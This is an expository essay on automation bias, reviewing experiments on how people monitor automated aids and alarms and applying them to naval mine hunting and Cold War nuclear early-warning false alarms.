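In a second experiment in 1993, Parasuraman and colleagues removed the steering and fuel tasks, so participants had only the gauges to watch. Participants then caught most failures, whether the automated routine's reliability was constant or variable. Merritt and colleagues conclude from such results that complacency involves shifting attention from the automated task to the manual ones. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* applies the same idea to clinicians, who are least likely to catch an error when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once, and they are near the end of a shift.

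But Lyell and Coiera also found automation bias in people with a single task. These tasks usually involved diagnosis rather than monitoring, and they had high *verification complexity*, meaning that it was hard to work out whether the automation was right. To confirm a diagnosis, a person may have to collect several findings and remember them while reasoning about them, which takes more effort than glancing at a gauge. Lyell and Coiera therefore suggest that bias depends on mental load, which can be high even when a person has only one task, if that task is hard.

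Later experiments complicate this explanation. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a test with 120 final-year medical students, in which the experimenters varied the complexity of the task and interrupted some participants. When the software was wrong, the students made errors of omission and commission, but contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither complexity nor interruptions affected how many. When the software was right, it greatly reduced prescribing errors.

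In a study by Rosbach and colleagues, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then with AI advice. Time pressure did not make them more likely to abandon a correct estimate for wrong advice, but when they did so under pressure, their estimates got considerably worse.

These results do not show that busier people always check less. Extra work probably reduces checking most when the two compete directly, as steering competed with watching the gauges in the 1993 study. An interruption that leaves enough time to look up a drug afterwards may have little effect. In missile warning, checking can require data from a second sensor and someone to interpret it within a few minutes, so both the difficulty and the lack of time would discourage it.

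### Trust, saved effort or divided attention

Jovchevski and colleagues contrast two explanations of automation bias. On the cognitive-heuristic account, which they trace to Mosier and Skitka, people prefer to minimize mental effort, so they accept the machine's output as a shortcut instead of gathering evidence. On the overtrust account, people follow the machine because they think it is more capable than it is. Merritt and colleagues emphasize competing tasks, which gives a third explanation, in which an operator may judge the system accurately and be willing to make the effort, but have too little attention for everything on her screens.

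The explanations imply different remedies. If overtrust is the cause, an operator who learns the system's true error rate should check more. If people skip checks to save effort, making checks easier should help. If their attention is divided, they need fewer other tasks.

Some evidence suggests that people overtrust automation. Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) asked people to predict how well an automated aid and a human assistant would perform, and most expected the aid to do much better. Explaining why the aid might make mistakes increased their trust in it, even after they had learned that it made twice as many errors as they did.

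Other evidence shows that trust alone does not predict what people do. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, review cases in which people reported high trust but chose to work by hand, and others in which they reported low trust but relied on poor automation, especially when busy. Merritt and colleagues asked 475 people online how often they would check automated systems in imagined situations. Attitudes towards monitoring helped predict the answers, even after the researchers controlled for people's general tendency to trust machines. But people may check less at work than they say they would.

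Experiments by Skitka and colleagues suggest how to reconcile the accounts. In their earlier work, where all the evidence was easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a computer's advice against the evidence. In a later experiment, where the information took effort to get, such beliefs were only weakly related to commission errors. Skitka and colleagues concluded that attention and effort matter more when information is hard to obtain. Overtrust may explain why people follow a machine against evidence in front of them, while saved effort and divided attention may explain why they never looked for the evidence.

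Jovchevski and colleagues argue that strong automation bias involves *epistemic deference*, which means treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own only because of who or what made it. They accept that deference can be rational, especially when a system is much better than people at a task that people cannot check. They object when an operator follows the system despite having evidence that it is wrong.

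Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is well calibrated when it matches the system's real abilities, however confident the user feels, so an operator can overtrust a system even when she has good reason to doubt her own judgement. They imagine a loan officer who thinks an applicant is probably creditworthy but isn't sure. He knows that the AI learned from data with too few people who, like this applicant, do irregular work, but he still accepts its high-risk label because it has usually been right. His uncertainty does not excuse him, because he had a specific reason to distrust the system in this case.

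The loan officer is a convincing example, but the pathology study is weaker evidence of overtrust than Jovchevski and colleagues suggest. In 560 estimates, the experts switched to advice that contradicted their own view 67 times. They gave up a correct estimate in 38 of those cases and improved their accuracy in the other 29. If switching were equally likely to hurt or help, a split at least this uneven would occur about a third of the time. Someone who sensibly defers to a better judge will sometimes abandon a correct answer, so the 38 errors have to be weighed against the 29 improvements.

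A trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) provides better evidence. Players judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate, then received advice before deciding whether to cooperate themselves. Among players who thought the partner very unlikely to cooperate, 6% cooperated in the control group, compared with 44% when advice to cooperate was labelled as coming from an AI. Advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. The AI label alone seems to have made players trust the advice more. But they had not watched the AI succeed for years, so the result is evidence about the effect of AI's reputation and offers little about the effect of a long record.

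### When checking rarely is the right choice

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that experimenters were calling people complacent without knowing how often those people should have checked. Attention is limited, so a person with several tasks should look least often at the one that least needs attention. Even someone who divides her attention perfectly will miss some failures. If a malfunction shows for 10 seconds and the best schedule has her look at the gauge every 30 seconds, she will miss two out of three malfunctions.

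For a single "no threat" report, a check is worthwhile if

q × d × L > k

where q is the chance that the report is wrong, d is the chance that the check would reveal the error, L is the harm that discovering it would prevent, and k is what the check costs, including other work left undone. The coastal radar introduced earlier misses a threat in about one of every 4,900 "no threat" reports. If a check takes a minute and reveals half of the missed threats, an officer must spend about 165 hours checking to find one. In the wartime strait, where about one such report in 46 is wrong, she would find a missed threat for every hour and a half of checking. The best checking rate therefore depends on the situation as well as on the machine.

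Some faults persist until someone finds them, such as a disconnected sensor. Suppose they arise at an average rate of r a day, each day with an undiscovered fault costs h on average, and operators check every T days. If a check always reveals the fault and faults are rare, a fault lasts about T/2 days before they find it. The total daily cost is

k/T + r × h × T/2

More frequent checks raise the first term and lower the second. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which gives

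T = √(2k / (r × h))

Suppose a check takes one hour of work, a fault arises about once in 1,000 days, and each day with an undiscovered fault does as much harm as losing 20 hours of work. The best interval between checks is then ten days. If faults were 100 times rarer, it would be 100 days, so it makes sense to check a more reliable system less often. But if an undiscovered fault were also 100 times as harmful, the best interval would be ten days again.

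For a missile-warning system, h is the chance of an attack that day multiplied by the additional harm if the system misses it. The chance is tiny and the harm enormous, but a crew can't learn either from daily experience. They learn only that each check takes effort and almost never finds anything. An operator who learns from experience alone will therefore tend to check too little when misses are rare and very harmful.

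Uncertainty about the fault rate is another reason to check more. Suppose the operator is 90% sure that faults occur once in 100,000 days but thinks there is a 10% chance that they occur once in 100 days. Weighted by her confidence in each, the two rates average about one fault in 1,000 days, a hundred times the rate she thinks most likely. She should set her checking interval by that average. Checks also help her learn how reliable the system is, a benefit the formula leaves out.

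Experienced operators can save effort by choosing when to check. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, observed railway signallers in four British control centres who supervised software that sets routes for trains. The software does not show which route it will choose next, so signallers rely on experience to decide when to step in. In a pilot study, signallers watched the screen intently, hand on the trackerball, while waiting for the right moment to intervene. Of the aspects of trust the researchers measured, understanding of the automation was the strongest, ahead of the reliability and competence that laboratory studies emphasise. Signallers can learn when the software makes poor decisions because they see its decisions all day, an opportunity that a warning crew lacks.

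Moray and Inagaki's objection weakens the 1993 experiment but does not fully explain its result. Some participants with constant reliability had a routine that missed seven of every 16 malfunctions. The variable routine missed fewer on average, so these participants had more to gain from checking. Yet the two constant groups together caught only about 33% of the malfunctions their routines missed. Even if the group with the more reliable routine had caught none, the other group could have averaged at most about 66%, compared with 82% for participants whose routine varied in reliability. Efficient monitoring would not produce that difference unless participants had misjudged how often the routine failed.

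In 2008 Elin Bahner and colleagues measured how thoroughly people checked an automated aid in a life-support simulation. They worked out which readings a participant needed to confirm each of the aid's diagnoses, then counted how many of them participants opened. On average, people opened fewer than they needed. This shows incomplete checking more directly than a missed malfunction does, but skipping a reading can be sensible if the aid is good and other work is urgent.

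### Why people can underrate an aid and still check too little

People often underestimate an aid's reliability, as the previous section described, which seems to count against the overtrust account. Zhang and colleagues cite further evidence that people favour their own abilities. De Vries and colleagues found that people were generally biased towards trusting themselves over the system, and Kantowitz and colleagues found that people whose self-confidence exceeded their trust in an aid were more likely to ignore its advice, particularly in familiar places.

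An operator can underestimate an aid's average reliability and still trust it too much in a particular situation. Suppose an aid is right 95% of the time overall but only 30% of the time against a new kind of drone. An operator who thinks it is right 85% of the time underestimates it on average but greatly overestimates it when that drone appears. Even an operator with a low opinion of an aid may be too busy to check it.

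People also do not always keep the same opinion of an aid. In a simulated X-ray task by Pop and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues also review, the aid's reliability fell from 100% to 80% for one group, rose from 60% to 80% for another, and stayed at 80% for a third. People adjusted their estimates as performance changed, and those who expected the most of automation were the most sensitive to the change, although errors are still frequent at 80% reliability.

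According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators tend to underestimate the possibility of error in systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. Over a forty-year career of about 70,000 working hours, fewer than one operator in 100 would ever see such a system fail, and the others would have only its successes to judge it by.

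## Why operators treat silence and alarms differently

Operators are much more likely to find out about a detector's false alarms than about the threats it misses. When a false alarm sounds, people stop what they are doing, look for the threat and find nothing. After a miss they carry on as before, and unless the threat does visible harm, they may never learn of it. An operator may therefore work with a system for years and see many false alarms but no misses. It isn't obvious that she would overtrust such a system.

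### Reliance and compliance

In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Meyer distinguished reliance on a system's silence from compliance with its alarms. A radar officer who relies fully on the system gives all her attention to other work until an alarm sounds, and if she also complies fully, she drops that work as soon as it does.

Operators' responses to silence and to alarms should depend on different facts about the detector. As Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task* (2012), an operator should rely on silence to the extent that "no threat" reports are true, and comply with alarms to the extent that alarms are true. Misses should therefore reduce reliance, so that the operator starts watching the raw data herself and her other work suffers. False alarms should reduce compliance,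 so that she answers alarms late or ignores them.

This separation is not exact. When attacks are rare, halving the share of attacks a detector catches also roughly halves the share of its alarms that are true. But an operator who knows of ten false alarms and no misses has good reason to doubt the next alarm and little reason to doubt silence.

### Tests in simulated drone flights

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested the prediction in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, including some licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone, searched for targets on the ground and watched for system failures. An automated aid could sound an alert when something failed. When the aid was unreliable, false alarms were associated with poorer handling of system failures, while misses were associated with poorer performance on the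 other tasks. They concluded that reliance and compliance were relatively independent.

*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eyes of 39 student pilots in a similar simulation. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. Over ten system failures, the third group's aid made three false alarms and one miss, and the fourth group's made three misses and one false alarm. The experimenters told pilots with an imperfect aid which kind of error to expect.

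Pilots whose aid tended to miss failures spent 18.6% of their time looking at the system gauges, compared with 13% for pilots with no aid and 5.7% for those with the perfect aid. But when an alert sounded during a busy period, pilots with the miss-prone aid looked at the gauges within four seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. They relied less on the aid's silence but still complied with its alerts, as Meyer's distinction between reliance and compliance predicts.

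Pilots whose aid tended to raise false alarms took 16 seconds to look. During busy periods they detected only 42% of system failures, compared with 92% for pilots with no aid, even though most of the alerts they heard were true. When the pilots were not busy, every group detected every failure. The groups were small and each pilot met only ten failures, so the exact percentages could easily have been different.

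False alarms also affected what pilots did during silence. Pilots with the false-alarm-prone aid spent 11.3% of their time looking at the gauges, twice as much as those with the perfect aid, although their aid had missed only one failure. If pilots' responses to alarms and to silence were independent, a few false alarms should not have made them watch the gauges so much more closely between alerts.

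Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). They had 32 students use a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range, which counted as a failure, in 40 of the 80 trials. One group had no warning aid, and another had one that made no errors. A third group's aid caught all 40 failures but gave false alarms in 32 of the other 40 trials. A fourth group's aid gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

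Misses had no detectable effect on compliance. When the miss-prone aid sounded, participants responded in 0.37 seconds on average, about as fast as those with the perfect aid. Participants with no aid spotted the same failures in 0.91 seconds, but those with the false-alarm-prone aid took 1.69 seconds to respond to true alarms, probably because they checked the gauge before answering. Even so, they agreed with about a third of the false alarms.

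The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so participants could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. More surprisingly, they steered much less accurately in the seconds before any alarm than participants with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were looking at the gauge anyway. Dixon and colleagues concluded that misses damage only reliance, while false alarms can damage both reliance and compliance.

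The researchers offer several explanations for the poor steering. The frequent alarms may have disrupted it. Participants may also have noticed the false alarms, found them annoying and judged the aid to be bad overall, without considering which kind of error it made. Or they may have glanced at the gauge in advance to judge the next alarm faster, although they actually judged it more slowly. Looking in advance would have been sensible in this experiment. The aid sounded in nine trials out of ten, and nearly half of its alarms were false, so participants knew they would probably have to check the gauge within seconds. The poor steering is therefore weaker evidence of lost trust in silence than it first appears.

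Wiczorek and colleagues tested the second explanation by making both kinds of error equally visible. They asked 60 students to find the digit 3 in blurred images, half of which contained it. Before each image, a red cue signalled a threat or a green cue signalled none. After each answer, participants learned whether they had been right. They measured reliance by how much less ready participants were to report a threat after a green cue than they had been without cues.

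Participants relied on the green cues when 95% of red cues were correct, but not at all when only 75% were, even though 90% of green cues were correct in both groups. These figures imply that the aid with more false alarms missed slightly fewer targets, about 8% compared with 11%. Making green cues less accurate had no significant effect on compliance with red ones, but with about 15 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

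The greater visibility of false alarms cannot fully explain the difference, because participants in this experiment learned about both kinds of error. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of missing a threat than of raising a false alarm, so they stop relying on silence whenever anything lowers their trust in the system.

### Choosing the alarm threshold

Lowering an alarm's threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms. Wickens and colleagues note that designers generally choose a low threshold, so false alarms far outnumber misses.

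A simple cost calculation shows why. Let M be the harm from missing an attack and F the harm from a false alarm. With a base rate p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the average cost per report is:

p × (1 − s) × M + (1 − p) × f × F

The table applies this formula to the imaginary detector from earlier, which reports once a day and faces one attack in 100,000 days on average. The second row shows its original setting, and the other rows show the same sensor with a higher or lower threshold. The table gives the total harm over 100,000 days, counting the harm from one false alarm as one unit.

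| False alarms in 100,000 days | Attacks caught | Total cost if a miss is 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm | Total cost if a miss is 100,000 times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 7,400 | 74,000 |
| 100 | 50% | 5,100 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 78% | 3,200 | 23,000 |
| 5,000 | 93% | 5,700 | 12,000 |
| 10,000 | 96% | 10,400 | 13,500 |

If a miss does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the least harmful of these settings overall produces 1,000 false alarms. If a miss does 100,000 times as much harm, the least harmful setting produces 5,000. On these assumptions, a designer would be right to choose that second setting, even though it produces about 5,400 false alarms for every attack the detector catches.

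The harm from a false alarm depends on what people do when they hear it. If they confer briefly or check a second sensor, a false alarm takes a few minutes of work, and it makes sense to tolerate thousands of them. If they fire a missile, a false alarm may do as much harm as a miss. In that case, the first setting in the table would result in the least total harm, and an even higher threshold would reduce it further, although the detector would miss nearly every attack. A low threshold therefore suits an alarm that starts an assessment but is dangerous for one that triggers an irreversible response.

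The calculation leaves out how false alarms affect the people who hear them. Suppose a detector catches 78% of attacks and gives 1,000 false alarms in 100,000 days, and the crew acts on every alarm. Engineers then lower the threshold, so the detector catches 93% of attacks but gives more false alarms. If the crew starts ignoring more than about 16% of alarms and cannot tell the true ones from the false, it will respond to fewer attacks than before. The threshold that the calculation favors can therefore be too low once operators have become used to it.

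### Disbelief after repeated false alarms

At the setting with 5,000 false alarms, a crew would hear about 18 a year and could expect all of them to be false. The crew would probably assume that the next alarm was false too, rather than overtrust it. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and it is a serious objection to the idea that operators generally overtrust warning systems. In the drone experiments, participants who heard false alarms became slower to act on true ones.

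At the detector's original setting, by contrast, a crew hears a false alarm only once in 1,000 days on average, so about half of all crews would never hear one during a two-year posting. When an alarm finally came, these crews would have no experience of false alarms to make them hesitate, and they might well believe it if the detector had a reputation for accuracy. Engineers could make a crew more sceptical or more credulous by changing one setting on the detector.

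How operators respond to an alarm depends on more than how often alarms sound. Operators are probably most inclined to disbelieve an alarm when they find out quickly about false alarms, responding takes effort, and other work is waiting. They are probably most inclined to comply when alarms are rare, they never learned whether earlier alarms were correct, and they have no time or means to check.

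The cry-wolf effect doesn't prevent an operator from overtrusting silence. Suppose an officer has heard 50 false alarms and has never learned of a miss. She will probably doubt the next alarm, and will probably get on with other work while the system is silent. In peacetime both reactions are reasonable. Her mistake would be to conclude that the detector is good at catching attacks, and to trust its silence in a crisis too.

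Frequent false alarms may even encourage an officer to trust a radar's silence too much. She may reason that a radar which sounds for a flock of geese would certainly sound for a missile. If the geese set it off because engineers had chosen a low threshold, she would have a point, since a low threshold also catches more missiles. But if a faulty circuit caused the false alarms, they would not be evidence that the radar could detect a missile.

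The experiments partly contradict the idea that operators doubt alarms and trust silence. Dixon and colleagues used an aid that often gave false alarms but never missed a failure, yet participants apparently kept watching the gauge. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, frequent false alarms eliminated reliance. If warning crews reacted the same way, false alarms would lead them to check more during silence and so make fewer omission errors.

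Warning crews may well react differently from the participants in these experiments. In both experiments the target was present in half of the trials, so participants who checked the gauge or image in front of them often found it. A missile-warning crew that checks the raw data on a quiet day almost never finds anything, and some people in the warning chain have no raw data to check. Participants also learned after each trial whether they had answered correctly, so misses did not stay hidden. None of these experiments combined rare threats, frequent false alarms and undiscovered misses. It is reasonable to predict that operators in those conditions will distrust alarms and overtrust silence, but this still needs a direct test.

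### Searching for mines with an automated aid

Naval mine hunting is closer to military threat assessment than monitoring a gauge while doing a joystick task. An underwater vehicle scans the seabed with sonar, and operators search the images for mines among rocks and debris. Software can mark objects that look like mines, usually with a low threshold, because a missed mine can sink a ship.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021) asked 70 people from a Canadian university, none with experience of the task, to look for mines in real sonar images. The researchers had digitally inserted a mine into half of the images. Participants clicked on the mine or on a box marked "no mine". They completed two blocks of 50 images alone and two blocks of 100 with an aid that drew a rectangle around suspected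 mines.

The aid was right about 83% of the time in both aided blocks, but the researchers changed its threshold between them. At the higher threshold, it raised false alarms on 6 of the 50 images without a mine and missed 11 of the 50 mines. At the lower threshold, it raised 12 false alarms and missed 5 mines. Half of the participants started with the higher threshold and half with the lower. Before each aided block, the researchers told one group what false-alarm rate to expect and told the other group nothing. Participants received no feedback on their answers during these blocks.

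In a questionnaire, participants who knew the false-alarm rate reported more trust in the aid. The rate itself made no significant difference to trust in either group. This seems to be only weak evidence against the cry-wolf effect, because most of the aid's rectangles were correct, 87% at the higher threshold and 79% at the lower. The participants were also novices who received no feedback, so they may not have recognised many of the false alarms as false.

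Participants who did not know the aid's false-alarm rate reported mines more readily when that rate was higher and the aid marked more objects, although mines were no more common. Knocton and colleagues suggest that this was automation bias. Participants who knew the rate answered in much the same way at both thresholds. On the researchers' scale, where a lower score means greater readiness to report a mine, the uninformed group's average fell from 1.12 to 1.01 and the informed group's only from 1.12 to 1.09.

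The script told the informed participants that the aid would give a false alarm on 24% or 12% of the trials, but those were percentages of the images without a mine. The true figures were 12% and 6% of all images. Their steadier answers may therefore have come from a general warning that the aid often gave false alarms, and they do not show that people can use an exact error rate well.

Knowing the rate did not make participants significantly better at finding mines. The aid didn't help much either. Participants averaged 84% correct in their second block without it, 81% with the higher threshold and 82% with the lower. With the lower threshold, they were significantly worse at telling mines from other objects than in that unaided block, and they were less confident in their own ability. Two sources that are each right more than 80% of the time and make different mistakes should be more accurate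 together than either is alone, so participants were not combining the aid's results with their own judgement very well.

Real mine hunters are better trained, often more tired, and may search a whole data set without finding a threat. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 41 active-duty American military personnel with formal training in the task. They analysed results from the 36 who had verifiably stayed awake for the full period of about 24 hours.

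Participants searched long sonar images in four sessions, which began at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each image contained five objects of the main target type and five of two other types. Participants worked alone in one of the first two sessions. In the other three, an aid circled possible targets of the main type, and they accepted or rejected each circle. They also rated their confidence in every object they reported, from 1 to 5, as they would on a real mission, where the ratings help decide which forces investigate. The aid imitated systems in service, so its error rates are secret.

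Rested operators found about as many of the main targets with the aid (79.4%) as without it (78.7%). They also reported many harmless objects as targets, with or without it. Like the designers of such aids, these operators seem to prefer a false alarm to a miss. When rested, they accepted about 27% of the aid's wrong circles and rejected about 22% of its correct ones, so they considered its advice but did not always follow it.

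Fatigue barely changed what they found. In the last session they still detected 78% of the main targets, and they accepted and rejected circles at about the same rates as before. But their average confidence in false detections rose from 2.11 to 2.46, while their confidence in correct ones stayed the same. Their confidence had become a poorer guide to whether they were right, so a commander using it to decide where to send divers would have had worse information.

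Their trust in the aid fell over the same period, from 3.40 to 2.91 on a seven-point scale, but they accepted its circles about as often as before. A supervisor who saw only the questionnaires might have wrongly expected them to start ignoring the aid.

Smith and colleagues attribute the changes in confidence and trust to fatigue. They did not test a tired group without the aid, so they cannot tell whether the aid contributed to the false confidence or helped operators keep finding targets. In an earlier study by some of the same researchers, operators performed well without an aid after a similar period awake, and Smith and colleagues think expertise more likely explains why detection held up. By the last session, participants had also spent hours dismissing the aid's false alarms, which could have lowered their trust even if they had been well rested.

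The study's measures of overuse and underuse cover only operators' responses to the aid's circles, so they measure compliance. To measure reliance, the researchers would have had to compare how often operators found targets the aid missed with how often they found the same targets when working alone.

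## Nuclear early warning: false alarms, rare attacks and human judgement

Participants in the laboratory studies encountered a mine or a system failure every few seconds or minutes. No missile-warning crew has ever faced a nuclear attack, but several have seen one reported on their screens. In the best-documented cases, from 1979, 1980 and 1983, the crews disbelieved the report. These cases seem to be evidence against the idea that people overtrust warning systems, but the strength of that evidence depends on what other information the crews had and why they doubted their screens.

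### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that it looked like the attack American officers had practised for, aimed at command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. In fact, a simulated attack from a computer test had got into the live warning display.

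William Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. Odom (1979), in *NORAD False Alarm*, forwarded an explanation that Defense Secretary Harold Brown had written for Carter. According to Brown, NORAD's staff could not tell at first that the attack was simulated, and they rightly began to alert others. Within 60 seconds, officers at SAC and the Pentagon, who received some data straight from the sensors, noticed that NORAD's display conflicted with the sensor data. The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars were working normally and had detected none, and the satellites had reported no launches. In less than six minutes, the officers concluded that the attack was not real.

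By then the air defences had launched ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him. Brown wrote that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear forces, while Wright writes that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. Brown had the official reports but also an interest in reassuring the president. His version fits the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents whose account of that day mentions only the fighters and the command post.

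According to the Archive, nobody could explain how the test software reached the live display, so newspaper reports that someone had loaded the wrong tape were a distortion. Within two weeks, Brown told Carter that a new rule about connecting the test computer had made a recurrence impossible. But Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, reported after four months of tests that investigators could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

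The next false alarms had a different cause. NORAD continuously sent the other command posts a message to test the lines. It had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In May and June 1980, a faulty circuit randomly changed some of the zeros to 2s.

According to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, SAC's display showed 2 missiles and then 200 in the early hours of 3 June. In less than two minutes, SAC ordered its crews to their aircraft to start the engines. After six minutes, SAC's display showed 2,020 missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's display showed 200, then 220 intercontinental missiles that had supposedly all landed. NORAD's display, which received its data by another route, showed nothing.

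Hart and Goldwater found that all the command posts rejected the data within minutes, for three reasons. The sensors had detected no missiles, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and screens at different posts showed different attacks. An officer with a single screen and no telephone could have used only the second reason.

The alert lasted 33 minutes, far longer than the officers needed to decide. The Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior people, partly to end the incident by making sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference procedures also required Pacific Command to prepare its airborne command post for take-off. The aircraft took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack.

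On 6 June, the false attack appeared again while NORAD was running its system in the same configuration to find the fault. A software change meant to catch the error failed, and SAC's crews started their engines a second time. Brown explained that SAC took this precaution even when it knew the data were ambiguous. The crews' response is therefore poor evidence that anyone believed the warning.

In both the November and June alarms, officers could rule out an attack because the sensors showed nothing. This check is less useful when the sensor is wrong. On 3 October 1979, a radar misidentified an old rocket body, about to fall out of orbit, as a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts how the Pentagon woke Odom with news of a launch off Oregon. He later told Brzezinski that the call had made him wonder how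 to use "the remaining four or five minutes". Staff needed a second sensor, or knowledge of what was in orbit, to correct the radar's error.

### The Soviet alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded in a command centre near Moscow. The Soviet Union's satellite warning system, Oko, had reported the launch of an American missile, and it soon reported four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the warning false. The usual explanation is that the system misidentified sunlight reflected from clouds as the heat of rocket motors.

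In later interviews, Petrov gave several reasons for judging the alarm false. According to the magazine Physics Today, his main reason was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also doubted the satellite system, which the broadcaster RFE/RL describes as recently installed, and the ground radars detected nothing. But he also said, "I had a funny feeling in my gut."

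The radars can't have been a reason for Petrov's first judgement, because they would have detected real missiles only several minutes after the satellites did. The lack of a radar detection could only support a decision he had already made. According to a news account in the National Security Archive's collection, he relaxed only after the supposed missiles should have landed, about 23 minutes later. He gave his reasons years afterwards, when he knew he had been right, so they may be more orderly than his thinking at the time.

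It is also unclear what he told his superiors. NTI's *Russian systems show several missiles inbound from the United States*, a short entry from a non-profit group, says he decided not to report the warning. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that he reported a system malfunction instead of an attack. These accounts are compatible if NTI means only that he did not report an attack. Daily Kos' *World War III almost happened on this day 30 years ago* (2013), a blog post and so a weak source, is harder to fit with the usual story. It says five missiles were enough to trigger an automatic alert, which had already gone to the general staff. If so, Soviet commanders already had the warning, and Petrov gave them an expert's opinion that it was false. They accepted it or at least waited.

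His first two reasons were good, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose he had put the chance of an attack that night at 1%, and an alarm from a trustworthy detector multiplied the odds by 500. He should then have been about 83% sure of an attack. Suppose also that only one real attack in 100 would begin with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms would show so few. Taking the missile count into account lowers the chance of an attack to about 9%. If the new system also gave false alarms ten times as often as a trustworthy one, the chance falls to 1%, the same as before the alarm.

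Both steps depend on assumptions that other Soviet officers might have rejected. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that senior people in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in 1983. The KGB's leader, Yuri Andropov, had told his staff in 1981 that their main objective was not to miss preparations for one. Soviet planners also worried about a strike to kill the leadership before it could order retaliation, which an attacker might attempt with only a few missiles. An officer who took this possibility seriously would have found a warning of five missiles much less reassuring.

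Petrov's main reason for doubting the warning, the small size of the attack, would have misled an officer at NORAD in November 1979, when the false attack was enormous. The size of an apparent attack helps expose a false alarm only if the fault happens to produce an implausible number of missiles.

### Pearl Harbor and the cost of expecting no attack

On 7 December 1941, just after 7 a.m., two American privates at the Opana radar station in Hawaii detected a large group of aircraft more than 100 miles to the north. They telephoned the information centre, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, a fighter pilot with almost no training for the job, was on duty. Tyler knew that American bombers were due from California that morning. He assumed the radar had detected them and told the privates not to worry. The aircraft were Japanese, and they began bombing Pearl Harbor less than an hour later.

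The radar detected the aircraft but could not identify whose they were. Tyler had to work that out himself, and he did not reject any advice from the machine. His decision is remembered only because the aircraft were not American. He reasoned much as Petrov did 42 years later, that an attack was unlikely and that there was a good innocent explanation for what the equipment had found.

An officer who expects no attack is less likely to act on a false alarm, but also less likely to act on a true one. A peacetime alarm from the imaginary detector has only a 0.5% chance of being true, so an officer who acts only when an attack is more likely than not will dismiss every alarm. Together, the detector and officer would then have a sensitivity of zero, and making the detector more sensitive would not help.

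Operators can get more evidence before dismissing an alarm, as the American officers did in 1979 and 1980. They can also take precautions that are worthwhile even if an attack is unlikely. If the chance of attack is 0.5%, a precaution is worthwhile if it would prevent more than 200 times as much harm in an attack as it causes. In Hawaii, waking gun crews and fighter pilots on a Sunday morning would easily have met that condition. SAC followed the same logic when it had crews start their engines.

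Nuclear precautions can be dangerous in a way that waking gun crews is not, because an adversary may mistake them for preparations to attack. After the June alarms, journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers who detected an American alert might set off a "chain reaction". An unnamed defence official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones. The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev had already complained privately to Carter about the November alarm, calling such errors "fraught with a tremendous danger".

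American officials also saw the risk of becoming too used to false alarms. Brown told Carter he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead anyone to ignore a real one. Marshal Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote after the November alarm that there was a "complacency about handling them that disturbs me". In the first half of 1980, the command posts held 69 conferences, about one every two or three days, to evaluate detections of possible threats to North America, and none of the detections turned out to be an attack.

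Hart and Goldwater asked whether the crews could have dealt with a real attack that began while stray data were on their screens. During the June alarm, officers were busy tracing the source of numbers they knew were false. If the same display had then begun to show a real attack, they would have had good reason to disbelieve it. They would still have had direct data from the satellites and one of the radar systems, but would have had to notice those data amid what the senators called "an air of confusion".

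### How much a few harmless false alarms can prove

None of these alarms led to war, and that reassured officials. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States had in no way been close to unleashing nuclear war in June 1980, because people had recognized the machine's errors. Brown drew a similar lesson from the November 1979 alarm.

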